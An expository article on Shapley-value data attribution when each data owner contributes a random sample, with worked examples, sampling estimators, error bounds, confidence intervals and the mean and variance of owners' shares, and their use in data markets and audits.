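# Shapley attribution of training data when each owner's data is a random sample: mean, variance and use in audits

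## The Shapley value and why a data owner's share can vary

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the result of joint work among those who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might split the gains. Since 2019, machine-learning researchers have applied the rule to training data, the examples a model learns from. If a hospital, a publisher and a web archive all supply data for one model, the Shapley value assigns each of them a share of the model's accuracy or another measured property.

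An owner's Shapley share can change when the sampling and training are repeated, because owners often contribute only a random sample of their records and neural network training also involves random choices. Each owner's share therefore has a mean and a variance. The size of the variance matters to owners who expect payment and to auditors who want to know which data contributed to a model's behavior.

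### Training on pooled data as a game

The players in the game are data owners, the parties whose data enters training. They can be individuals or institutions. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, described a data market they were building with a large US hospital, in which patients submit parts of their medical records, analysts pay to train a model on them, and the payment must be split among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treated 22 health centres across the UK as the players and asked how much each centre's patients added to a model that predicts cancer.

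A coalition is any subset of the owners whose data a developer pools to train one model. Each coalition S has a utility, v(S), a single number measured on the model trained on that coalition's data alone. The utility is usually accuracy on test questions that the model did not see in training. The survey *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes utilities that score a model's output against the truth from utilities that are the output itself. An auditor could use the rate at which a model gives dangerous advice as the utility, and a large share would then mean that the owner's data tends to raise that rate.

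When owner i joins a coalition S, the utility changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This is the owner's marginal contribution to S, and it depends heavily on who is already there. A second archive of the same newspapers adds little to the first. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over everything that could already be there. With n owners, and with s for the number of owners in S, owner i's share is

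φ(i) = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one. The weight in front looks arbitrary until one thinks of the owners as arriving one at a time. There are n! possible orderings. In s! (n − s − 1)! of them, the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i. The weight is therefore the fraction of orderings in which i finds exactly S already assembled, and the same share has a second form:

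φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ ( v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ),

where the sum now runs over all orderings and P stands for the owners who come before i in each.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the utility of the full coalition. Symmetry means that two owners who would add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. The null-player axiom means that an owner who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. Additivity means that when the utility is a sum, such as a total score over many test questions, an owner's share of the total equals the sum of its shares for the individual questions.

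Efficiency is the axiom that people in machine learning dispute. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) reports the argument that a test score is not money, so the shares need not add up to it, and that many uses of data values need only a ranking. Rules that keep the other three axioms and drop efficiency are called semivalues. Each is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with its own weights.

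### Three owners, two of them alike

Suppose that owners A, B and C supply data for a classifier, and that utility is accuracy in percentage points above chance, so that a model trained on nothing scores zero. Alone, A and B each reach 30 and C reaches 10. In pairs, v(AB) = 36, v(AC) = 40 and v(BC) = 40. All three together reach 46. There are six orderings:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
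|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18 | 18 | 10 |

The subset form gives the same share for A. The empty coalition and the coalition BC each have weight 1/3, and B alone and C alone each have weight 1/6, so A's share is 30/3 + 6/3 + 6/6 + 30/6 = 18. The three owners' shares add up to 46, so they satisfy efficiency.

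A simpler measure, leave-one-out, is the drop in utility when one owner's data is removed from the full training set. Removing A's data lowers the utility from 46 to 40, a drop of 6. Removing B's also lowers it by 6, and removing C's lowers it by 10. Leave-one-out therefore ranks C first, although the Shapley value ranks C last on the same data.

The leave-one-out figures add up to 22 instead of 46 because A and B overlap. Each is worth 30 points alone, but together they are worth only 36, so a model could learn 24 of A's 30 points from B instead. Removing A while B stays in the training set therefore lowers the total by only 6 points, and the same is true for B. Leave-one-out credits the 24 points of overlap to neither, whereas the Shapley calculation credits them to whichever of the two is added first. Each comes before the other in half the orderings, so each receives an average of 12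 points on top of its own 6.

Both sets of numbers are correct. If A alone withdraws, accuracy falls by 6, so A's Shapley value of 18 would overstate the loss by a factor of three. If A and B both withdraw, accuracy falls by 36. This equals the sum of their Shapley values because C overlaps with neither, while their leave-one-out figures add up to only 12. The second case should worry an auditor because when two sources carry the same harmful material, leave-one-out can attribute almost none of the harm to either.

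Leave-one-out satisfies the null-player, symmetry and additivity axioms, although Ghorbani and Zou rejected it on the ground that it fails these conditions for equitable valuation. As Wang and Jia noted, it is a semivalue that places all its weight on the coalition of all the other owners, and the axiom it fails is efficiency. The better reason to prefer the Shapley value is that, as in the example, it still gives credit when either of two owners' data can replace the other's.

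An owner's share therefore depends on the other owners' data as well as its own. Without B in the game, A's share would be 30. With B, it is 18, even though A's data is the same. Shares can also be negative. Among the 22 health centres, Ghorbani and Zou found a clearly negative value for Nottingham in the prediction of colon cancer. They suspected that Nottingham's patients were unusual, because age is the strongest predictor of the disease in the wider population, but diagnosed and healthy patients in Nottingham showed no significant difference in age. One valuation cannot show whether Nottingham's value would stay negative with a fresh sample of its patients.

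### What can change when someone repeats the exercise

Even when the owners stay the same, their shares can vary with the data draw, the training seed, the selection of orderings, and the questions used to measure utility. Some of this variation is in the Shapley value itself, and the rest is estimation error, which more computation can reduce.

The data draw is the random selection of records from every owner's source. In an example from Jia and Pei's *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), two medical institutions each hold a million patient records but share only 500 per round. Once the records are drawn, the game is fixed. It is called a realised game, and its Shapley values are exact numbers. The next round draws other records and produces another game. Suppose that A's and B's samples resemble each other less in a second draw, so that v(AB) is 48 and v(ABC) is 58 while the other utilities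 stay the same. A's share rises from 18 to 24. Both values are correct for their records, and further computation on the first round's records would still give 18. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, had made the same point about single examples, whose Shapley values depend on which other examples are in the dataset, and they proposed reporting the average over draws. That average is the expected contribution, and the spread around it is the contribution variance. Jia and Pei aim to estimate both.

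Three owners have six orderings, but ten have more than 3.6 million, and each step along an ordering may need a newly trained model, so analysts average over a random selection of orderings. This introduces estimation error. An analyst who drew only the first two rows of the table above would report 30 for A and 6 for B, but including the remaining orderings, with the same data and models, would bring both figures to 18. Jia and Pei separate this error from the effect of the data draw, because a naive variance computed over repeated rounds mixes the two.

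The training seed is harder to classify. It determines the random choices inside a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches, so two runs on identical data can produce models with different scores. If v(S) means the score of one run, the utility is random and the seed's effect is part of the share. Wang and Jia considered a different definition, in which v(S) is the expected score over all seeds. The share is then a fixed number for a given dataset, and differences between runs become estimation error. An analyst can reduce that error by training several models for every coalition, but this multiplies an already large amount of computation. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argued that comparisons between coalitions become ill-defined where retraining is unstable or random. That seems too strong if the analyst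 states which definition is in use, since an expected score is well defined, but it is a fair criticism of valuations that don't specify one.

The questions used to measure utility also affect the result in two ways. If an auditor draws 500 prompts at random from a stated bank, the random draw adds estimation error, which more prompts would reduce. The choice of bank, and of the score computed on it, is part of the definition of the quantity being estimated, and it can change the result a great deal. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued the examples in eight public datasets twice, once using accuracy as the utility and once using the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.95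 on a breast-cancer dataset but −0.47 on a credit dataset, where examples that looked valuable under one score tended to look poor under the other. The standard errors over five repeated estimates were 0.01 or less in both cases, so chance in which orderings were sampled can't explain the difference.

Smaller changes can also affect the shares. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) kept the score and the training data fixed and added random noise to the test examples. The shares shrank toward zero, and fewer of them stayed positive. The classifier in these experiments labels each test example by its nearest neighbours in the training set. The noise changed which training examples were the neighbours, so credit spread out or cancelled. The result may not carry over to other kinds of model. Where it holds, the shift has a consistent direction, and averaging over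 more repetitions with the same noisy test set will not remove it.

The Shapley formula needs a utility for every coalition, however small. The utility of small coalitions is easy to overlook because it has no effect on the final model. Diehl and Wilson gave the example of a linear regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the ordinary fitting method has no unique answer, so the analyst must either switch to another method or treat such coalitions as worthless. Both choices are defensible, but they can distribute the credit differently. An analyst acting in bad faith could try several such definitions and publish the one that favours a chosen owner. An audit would therefore need to fix the utility for coalitions of every size before anyone sees the shares.

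### Two readings of the audit question

Auditors want to know whose data shaped a model's behaviour, and by how much. Researchers call this general task training data attribution. The question has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It may be about one particular model, the one a company trained on a certain day and then released, or about the training process and whose data influences the models it produces.

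The Shapley value as described so far is calculated by training fresh models on many coalitions, so it measures an average contribution to what the learning algorithm produces, even when the person asking has one model in mind. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that it therefore assigns the same scores to every model the algorithm might have produced from the full data. They argued that in practice people mostly care about the particular model they have. Their alternative follows a single training run and credits each example for its effect at each update.

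*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the expected squared error of any method that predicts how a model would behave after training on altered data into two parts. The first is the squared distance between the prediction and the average behaviour over seeds, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variance of the behaviour over seeds, which no method can reduce. To study one particular model rather than the average over seeds, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights and the order of the data, which makes the variance zero. Under those conditions, their predictions for a two-billion-parameter language model had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the losses measured after they removed random 1% subsets of its fine-tuning data and retrained. The effect of removing data on a particular model can therefore be predicted precisely, at least when the removal is that small, but removing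 the data of an owner who supplied a third of the total is a much larger change.

Fixing the seed involves a convention. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, observed that even with the released model held fixed, many different models might have resulted from training without a given example. Keeping the same initial weights and batch order selects one of them. That choice is reasonable, but the developer might have used another seed if the data had been different, and the released model doesn't determine which seed that would have been.

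The answer to the question about the process includes the spread over seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and defines the influence of data as the change in that distribution when the data is absent. This change may be in the models' average behaviour or in how much it varies from run to run.

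The right reading depends on who is asking. A person harmed by a released model has a complaint about that particular model, so the data draw and seed are fixed. A developer deciding whether to license a source again wants to know about future models, so the draw and seed should vary in the calculation as they will in reality. The two answers can differ. If A's share averages 18 over many runs but ranges from 2 to 34, the average is useful to the developer but is a poor measure of how much A shaped the released model.

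## Fixed datasets: error from sampling only some orderings

To measure how shares vary between data draws, an analyst first has to compute the shares for one draw. If the records, the test questions and each coalition's model are fixed, the only error comes from the orderings the analyst did not examine.

### Permutation sampling

The usual method is permutation sampling, which Castro, Gómez and Tejada described in 2009. The analyst proceeds as follows:

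1. Draw one of the n! orderings at random, each with the same probability.
2. Start from the empty coalition and add the owners one at a time in that order. After each addition, train a model on the data assembled so far and measure its utility.
3. Credit each owner with the change in utility at the step where it joined.
4. Repeat this for m orderings and average each owner's m credits.

The average is unbiased. The credits in each ordering add up to the utility of the full coalition, so the estimated shares satisfy efficiency even when m is 1.

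The standard error of owner i's estimate after m sampled orderings is σ(i)/√m, where σ(i) is the standard deviation of that owner's marginal contribution across orderings. In the three-owner example, A adds 30 in half the orderings and 6 in the other half, so the standard deviation is 12. The standard error is 1.2 points after 100 orderings, and halving it requires 400 orderings. C adds 10 in every ordering, so one ordering gives C's share exactly. In practice, the analyst doesn't know σ(i) and estimates it from the same m marginal contributions.

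The error can be large even with many orderings. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, valued single images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They repeated the estimate 50 times, using 1,000 orderings each time. They judged the spread between repetitions too large, relative to the values, for a data market.

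### Stopping an ordering early

Ghorbani and Zou trained fewer models with a method they called Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley. The analyst stops adding owners once the current coalition's utility is within a set tolerance of the full coalition's, and credits the remaining owners with zero. To choose the tolerance, Ghorbani and Zou resampled the test questions with replacement and measured how much one model's score varied. They saw no need to estimate a share more precisely than the score it is based on, and they reported that truncation substantially reduced computation without significant bias.

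However, stopping early introduces some bias, which more orderings do not remove. With a tolerance of 7 points in the three-owner example, the analyst would stop whenever C and one other owner had joined, because v(AC) and v(BC) are both 40 and the full utility is 46. The last owner would then get 0 instead of 6. Over all six orderings, A and B would average 16 each instead of 18, and the three shares would add up to 42. A tolerance of 7 is carelessly large, but a smaller one can produce the same kind of error.

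Ghorbani and Zou expect the bias to be small because one more training point changes little once the training set is large. That is much less convincing when the player is a publisher or a hospital, since the last to join may bring a third of the data. Stopping also depends only on the coalition's total utility. If the two remaining owners would move the utility by +10 and −10, the coalition is already at the full utility and both get zero. An auditor trying to find out which source raises the rate of some behaviour would then miss that source's effect.

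### How many orderings are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer from very weak assumptions, namely that the sampled credits are independent and lie in a known range. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. For an average of m credits,

P( |estimate − φ(i)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2mε²/2² ) = 2 exp( −mε²/2 ).

The chance that at least one of n owners' estimates is off by ε or more is at most n times as large. Requiring 2n exp(−mε²/2) ≤ δ and solving for m gives

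m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

For 10 owners, an error of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 120,000 orderings, or 1.2 million steps at which the analyst might have to train a model. But 10 owners form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions, so many orderings pass through the same ones. An analyst who trains each coalition's model once and stores the scores can calculate the exact values with the subset formula. By this count, full enumeration takes fewer training runs for up to 21 owners. At 22, the number of health centres in Ghorbani and Zou's study, there are about 4.2 million coalitions and 3 million steps, and hardly anyone could train that many models.

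The normal approximation gives a much smaller number of orderings. If one owner's marginal contribution has a standard deviation of 0.05, a 95% margin of ±0.01 requires (1.96 × 0.05/0.01)² ≈ 96 orderings. The table lists the number of orderings for different requirements at the same error and confidence.

| Requirement, with 10 owners | Orderings |
|---|---|
| One owner within 0.01, normal approximation, standard deviation 0.05 | 96 |
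| All ten within 0.01, normal approximation, standard deviation 0.05 each | 197 |
| One owner within 0.01, Hoeffding | 74,000 |
| All ten within 0.01, Hoeffding | 120,000 |
| Root of the ten summed squared errors within 0.01, Hoeffding | 1,200,000 |

The last row is the bound that Jia and colleagues used. It is n times larger than the one derived above because it limits the combined error of all the owners, not each owner's error separately. Wu, Jia and colleagues took the width of the range to be 1 when the utility is accuracy, so their bound for a single owner would be about 18,000 orderings here, a quarter of the figure in the table. That width is correct only if extra data never lowers accuracy, and the negative value for Nottingham shows that it can.

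Most of the gap between 96 and 74,000 orderings comes from the standard deviation. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for an owner who adds 1 in half the orderings and −1 in the other half. That owner's standard deviation is 1, which is 20 times the 0.05 used to get 96. The number of orderings needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so this difference alone raises it by a factor of 400. Real contributions are rarely so extreme, so the Hoeffding figure is a poor guide to how many orderings to sample.

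But the normal approximation can fail when an owner rarely adds anything but adds a lot when it does. Suppose an owner adds 0.5 in 1% of orderings and nothing in the rest. The standard deviation is again about 0.05, but there is a 38% chance that the owner adds nothing in any of 96 random orderings. The analyst would then report a share of zero with a margin of error of zero. The true share is 0.005, so the estimate is close enough, but the stated margin is wrong.

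### Sampling by coalition size

An owner is equally likely to appear in any position of a random ordering, so its Shapley value is also the unweighted average, over coalition sizes from 0 to n − 1, of its mean marginal contribution to coalitions of that size. For A, those means are 30 with no other owners, 18 with one and 6 with both, so its Shapley value is 18.

Permutation sampling leaves to chance how often A joins a coalition of each size. Stratified sampling fixes the number of samples at each size, so only the choice of coalitions within each size is random. This is different from stratifying the records that a hospital draws from its own files. In the example, A's variance over orderings is 144, of which 96 comes from differences between sizes. Taking equal numbers of samples at each size reduces the variance of the estimate from 144/m to 48/m. A can join only one coalition at size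 0 and one at size 2, so one sample is enough for each. Using all the other samples at size 1 reduces the variance to about 16/m.

The general rule is to make the number of samples at each size proportional to the standard deviation of the contributions at that size. Wu and colleagues proved that this allocation never gives a larger variance than permutation sampling. Because the standard deviations are unknown in advance, they proposed using a bound instead. For many learning algorithms, adding one example to k others has an effect of at most a constant divided by k + 1, so they made the number of samples at size k proportional to 1/(k + 1), or to 1/(k + 1) raised to a power between one half and one.

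They tested this on nine datasets with logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each training set had 100 examples, each method took 150 samples, and they repeated every estimate 30 times. The variance was 22 to 43 times smaller than with permutation sampling. Taking equal numbers of samples at every size reduced the variance by a factor of 16 to 25, and on a credit-card dataset it did slightly better than the 1/(k + 1) rule, so most of the gain came from stratification. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because a stratified sample needs two trained models, with and without the example, whereas each step along an ordering needs about one. For the same number of trained models, the advantage would be roughly half as large, but still large.

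It is less clear how well stratified sampling works when the players are whole institutions. Wu and colleagues split 2,000 FashionMNIST images at random into 20 groups of 100. When they removed the groups with the highest estimated values first, accuracy fell faster if the estimates came from stratified sampling. But randomly formed groups are much more alike than real owners are. A large owner's effect need not shrink as 1/(k + 1), and some behaviours may appear only when the training set is large. In that case, the rule would put most of the samples at small coalition sizes, where the owner's effect varies little. An analyst with few owners could avoid this problem by running a small pilot at each size and estimating the standard deviations directly.

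Antithetic sampling, another technique in the survey by Lin and colleagues, pairs each ordering with its reverse. In the three-owner example, every pair averages to exactly 18, 18 and 10, because A precedes B in one ordering and follows B in the other. A pair averages to the exact Shapley values when owners' data interact only two at a time, but interactions among three or more owners leave some error.

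Jia and colleagues also proposed a method that uses each trained model to help estimate every owner's value. The analyst draws random coalitions, measures their utilities, and uses each measurement to estimate the difference in value between every owner inside the coalition and every owner outside it. The analyst then finds shares that fit these differences and add up to the total. The number of utility measurements grows roughly as n(log n)² instead of n² log n. According to Lin and colleagues, ordinary Monte Carlo sampling has nevertheless remained the most widely used technique.

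Some researchers train a second model to predict the Shapley values. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) takes a similar approach, using neural modelling to value training data. Once trained, such a model needs little compute to make predictions, but Lin and colleagues caution that it generally has to learn from many accurate Shapley values or good substitutes for them. The approach may suit a dataset with many thousands of examples, but with ten owners there are only ten values, and an analyst who had them would not need a predictor.

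### Confidence intervals from U-statistics

All the margins of error so far treat the dataset as given. *Uncertainty Quantification of Data Shapley via Statistical Inference* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a different kind of interval, in which each player is a single record and the other n − 1 records are independent draws from one distribution. For any size s, a record's mean marginal contribution to all coalitions of s other records is then a U-statistic, an average of a function over all subsets of a given size from a random sample. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 when such averages are approximately normal, and later statisticians extended the theory to subsets whose size grows with the sample.

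The resulting 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √( Σ s² ζ(s) / (K² (n − 1)) ),

where the sum runs over sizes s from 1 to K − 1. The quantity ζ(s) measures how much a single other record matters. Hold one other record fixed, average the valued record's contribution over random coalitions of size s that include the fixed one, and take the variance of that average as the fixed record changes. Wu and colleagues offered two ways to estimate it. One follows this description literally, with a loop inside a loop. The other draws just two random coalitions around each fixed record and takes the covariance of the two contributions, which is faster but noisier.

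The theorem requires the number of sampled coalitions at each size to grow faster than n, which makes the error from sampling coalitions negligible. The cut-off K must grow like a power of n between n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), so with 500 records the estimate uses only coalitions of up to about 21 others. Adding a record to s others must change the utility by at most a constant divided by s + 1, and ζ(s) must stay above some fixed positive number.

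The last two conditions conflict. If the contributions shrink toward zero as s grows, their variance does too, and ζ(s) cannot stay above a fixed floor. *Approximating high-dimensional infinite-order U-statistics* (2019) lists this shrinkage among the challenges of letting the subset size grow. The floor is needed here because the estimate omits large coalitions. The resulting error is harmless only if it is small compared with the width of the interval, and the floor keeps the interval wide. Without it, the interval could be narrow and centred in the wrong place.

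The evidence for the intervals therefore comes mainly from experiments. For ten records that Wu and colleagues listed, nominal 95% intervals contained 96% to 98% of the estimated values with 100 records in the dataset, and 98% to 99% with 500. Coverage further above 95% means the intervals are wider than necessary, although Wu and colleagues presented the rise as a good sign. One likely cause is the nested loop, because with few inner repetitions the leftover noise inflates the estimate of ζ(s). The experiments also compared the intervals with estimated values, so they would not reveal an error that all the estimates share.

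Wu and colleagues also tested the intervals on a simulated sale. A buyer mixed 30 of a seller's FashionMNIST records with 30 of their own and computed an interval for the value of each of the seller's records. The seller's stated values fell inside these intervals. When the researchers swapped the labels "shirt" and "T-shirt" on five records, the stated values for those five fell outside. The test resembles a small audit, but it works only if the buyer's and seller's data come from the same distribution, which is often what is in doubt.

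Such an interval describes how a record's value would change if someone kept that record but replaced all the *other* records with fresh ones from the same distribution. Its target is the average over draws that Ghorbani and colleagues had proposed. A hospital that sends a new sample of its patients each round also changes its own data, which the formula does not account for. The formula also leaves out the effect of the training seed, which hardly matters for logistic regression, since it normally has a single best fit, but can matter a great deal for neural networks.

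An interval based only on sampled orderings covers even less, and it can have zero width even when the share is highly uncertain. In an example from Jia and Pei, owner i adds the same amount, wX, to every coalition, where w is a fixed weight and X depends on the random data draw. One ordering then gives the owner's exact share for that draw, with a standard error of zero. Across draws, however, the share's variance is w² times the variance of X.

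## Random payoffs: the mean and variance of a Shapley value

When owners supply random samples, the utility of every coalition is a random variable, and so is every owner's share. Game theorists studied such cooperative games long before anyone applied them to training data. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) traces the first model to Charnes and Granot in the 1970s. In that model, players agree on payments before they know what they will earn. The full coalition promises its members amounts that add up to a chosen quantile of its uncertain payoff, such as the median. Once the payoff is known, the players adjust the promises, for example by scaling them all by the same factor.

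Suijs, Borm and colleagues (1995), in *Cooperative games with stochastic payoffs*, wanted a model in which players could differ in their attitude to risk. If X is the coalition's random payoff, member i receives

d(i) + r(i) × ( X − E[X] ),

where the d's add up to the expected payoff E[X], and the r's are non-negative and add up to 1. The d's divide the expected payoff and the r's divide the risk. In one of their examples, an investor with bonds that pay a certain 5 joins another whose asset has an expected revenue of 4. With d = (5, 4) and r = (0, 1), the first investor keeps a certain income and the second bears all the risk.

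Suijs and colleagues pointed out that random payoffs cause no difficulty if the players can wait to see them before dividing anything. If the players must divide a random payoff in advance, even the definition of the Shapley value becomes ambiguous. *On Three Shapley-Like Solutions for Cooperative Games with Random Payoffs* (Timmer, Borm and Tijs, 2000) shows that three formulas that all give the Shapley value in a game with fixed payoffs can then give three different answers. The difficulty is in subtracting what the earlier players are owed to find what a new player adds. Each earlier player's claim must be converted into a fraction of the larger coalition's payoff that the player would find equally attractive, and players with different attitudes to risk make different conversions.

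Analysts who value training data mostly avoid this problem because they calculate the shares after the data are drawn, when the game's utilities are fixed. The problem would return if a data market promised hospitals their payments before drawing any records.

### Variance over coalitions in a fixed game

Kargin (2003), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, defined a player's "Shapley uncertainty" as the variance of the player's marginal contribution over the random coalitions the player joins. The Shapley value is the mean of that marginal contribution. The game is fixed and only the coalition is random, so Shapley uncertainty is not contribution variance, though the two are easy to confuse. In the earlier three-owner example, Shapley uncertainty is 144 for A and zero for C.

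Kargin had in mind models of bargaining in which chance decides the order in which players make offers. A player's payoff depends on that order, so the variance is a risk to the player. Kargin gave a game in which three players all have a Shapley value of 20, but their uncertainties are 299, 230 and 155, so a cautious player would prefer the third position. Data owners face no such risk if the market pays them the average over all orderings. For them, Kargin's measure matters only because it determines how many orderings the analyst needs to sample.

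One of Kargin's applications shows how the two kinds of variance can be confused. An epidemiological study had used the Shapley value to divide responsibility for heart attacks among smoking and three types of cholesterol. Smoking received 0.21, LDL cholesterol 0.41, and the other two types 0.08 and 0.07. The square roots of their Shapley uncertainties were 0.11, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06, and Kargin concluded from a standard significance test that only LDL and smoking had significant effects. But that test requires the variation that would come from repeating the study on other patients. The Shapley uncertainty instead measures variation over orderings, which would be just as large if the study had covered every patient in the world.

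Either variance can be zero while the other is large. If an owner's contribution is the same for every coalition but changes with the records drawn, Kargin's measure is zero and the contribution variance is positive. If each owner submits the same records every round and training is deterministic, the contribution variance is zero, but Kargin's measure for A can still be 144. In a two-player game, Kargin's measure is always the same for both players, because their credits add up to the same total in either ordering, but their contribution variances can differ.

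### Axioms for random shares

Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, extended Shapley's axioms to random payoffs to explain the predictions of Gaussian processes, models that give a probability distribution over functions instead of a single function. Their players are a model's input variables, but the theorem applies to any players, including data owners. It assumes that the empty coalition has a fixed payoff and that all payoffs have finite variance. The shares' variances need finite variance to exist, but the uniqueness result does not depend on it. There are three axioms instead of four. Additivity, which they call linearity, is unchanged. Symmetry now requires that relabelling the players only relabels their shares. Efficiency now covers null players as well. If the members of some group determine every coalition's payoff, their shares must add up to the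 full payoff, which leaves nothing for anyone else.

The equalities hold between the random variables themselves, so the shares add up to the full utility in every draw, not just on average. The only rule that satisfies all three axioms is the usual Shapley formula with random utilities in place of fixed ones. Ma, Gao and colleagues had already proved the same theorem in a different way in *The Shapley Value for Stochastic Cooperative Game* (2008), as Chau and colleagues acknowledged.

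The proof by Chau and colleagues starts from a game in which a coalition earns a random amount C if it contains every member of a group R, and nothing otherwise. The members of R are interchangeable and the other players add nothing, so symmetry and efficiency give each member C divided by the size of R. Every game is a sum of such games, one for each group, where the amount for a group is its own payoff minus the amounts for all the smaller groups inside it. By linearity, a player's share is the sum of its shares in these simple games, which works out to the Shapley formula.

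By symmetry, if swapping two hospitals would leave the joint distribution of all the coalitions' utilities unchanged, their shares have the same distribution, and therefore the same mean and variance. Their shares may still differ in any one round because their records differ.

### The mean needs averages, the variance needs covariances

Write w(S) for the Shapley weight s! (n − s − 1)! / n!. These weights are fixed numbers, so the expectation passes through the sum:

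E[φ(i)] = Σ w(S) × ( E[v(S ∪ {i})] − E[v(S)] ).

The right-hand side is the Shapley value of the mean game, an ordinary game in which each coalition's utility is averaged over data draws. An owner's expected contribution is therefore its Shapley value in that game.

For the variance, write Δ(S) for owner i's marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Then

Var(φ(i)) = Σ Σ w(S) w(T) × Cov( Δ(S), Δ(T) ),

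where S and T each run over all the coalitions without i. Each covariance expands into four covariances between coalition utilities:

Cov(v(S ∪ {i}), v(T ∪ {i})) − Cov(v(S ∪ {i}), v(T)) − Cov(v(S), v(T ∪ {i})) + Cov(v(S), v(T)).

With ten owners, there are 512 coalitions without i and about 262,000 pairs.

Coalition utilities vary together because the coalitions share records. A good sample from one hospital improves every coalition that includes the hospital. An analyst who used separate draws for different coalitions would still find the right mean but usually get the variance wrong. Suppose two owners contribute independent amounts X₁ and X₂, with variances 1 and 9, and utility is their sum. The shares are then X₁ and X₂, with the same variances. If the analyst used three separate draws, one for each owner alone and one for the pair, both calculated shares would have a variance of (1 +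 9 + 10)/4 = 5.

Although the mean of the share is the Shapley value of the mean game, Chau and colleagues showed that its variance is not, in general, the Shapley value of the variance game. In the variance game, a coalition's utility is the variance of its payoff, so the Shapley value subtracts Var(v(S)) from Var(v(S ∪ {i})). But the variance of the difference between two independent random variables is the sum of their variances.

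Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2018), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, computed the Shapley value in the variance game for a portfolio whose return is the sum of its assets' returns X₁, …, Xₙ. Adding asset i to a smaller portfolio raises the variance by Var(Xᵢ) plus twice the covariance of Xᵢ with the return on each asset already there. Each other asset comes before i in half the orderings, so averaging over the orderings cancels the factor of two. Asset i's Shapley value in the variance game is therefore the covariance of Xᵢ with the return on the whole portfolio. If the returns are independent, this covariance equals Var(Xᵢ), which is also the variance of the asset's share of the return, so the shortcut gives the correct variance in that case.

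When returns are correlated, the Shapley values of the variance game can differ greatly from the variances of the shares. In an example from Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, X₁ has variance 1 and X₂ = −2X₁. The Shapley values of the variance game are −1 and 2, whereas the variances of the two shares are 1 and 4. The first asset's value is negative because it hedges some of the second's risk. A developer might use the variance game to find out which owners cause swings in the final model's accuracy. A hospital that wants to know how much its own payment will vary needs the variance of its share.

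Jia and Pei stated that the mean has a closed form if every expected marginal contribution has one, and that the variance has a closed form if all the variances and covariances of the marginal contributions do. Both statements follow directly from the formulas above. When the payoff is the accuracy of a neural network trained on a random sample, even the expected marginal contribution usually has no closed form, so Jia and Pei also developed estimators based on repeated draws.

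Their solved example is the additive game described earlier, now with normally distributed draws. Owner i adds w(i)X(i) to every coalition, so its share is also w(i)X(i). If X(i) has mean μ(i) and variance σ(i)², then

E[φ(i)] = w(i) μ(i),  Var(φ(i)) = w(i)² σ(i)².

Neither result requires X(i) to be normally distributed. If it is, the share is also normal and falls within 1.96 × |w(i)| × σ(i) of its mean in 95% of draws. If X(i) is an average over independently drawn records, σ(i)² is inversely proportional to the number of records. A hospital that sent 2,000 records instead of 500 would then have a quarter of the variance.

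In the additive game, the mean and variance of an owner's share depend only on that owner's source and weight. The value of real training data is rarely additive, because one owner's records can make another's redundant.

### Two owners who each draw 0 or 1

Suppose two owners each independently draw a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the utility of a coalition is the largest number its members drew. A 1 could stand for a sample that includes enough cases of a rare disease for a model to recognise it. A second such sample adds nothing. Owner 1's Shapley value is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds after owner 2.

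| Draws (owner 1, owner 2) | Utility of both | Owner 1's share | Owner 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The four rows are equally likely, so owner 1's mean share is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 3/8. The mean game gives the same answer. Each owner alone has an average utility of 1/2 and the pair has 3/4, so each receives half of 3/4. The mean of the squared share is (1 + 1/4)/4 = 20/64, and subtracting (3/8)² = 9/64 leaves a variance of 11/64.

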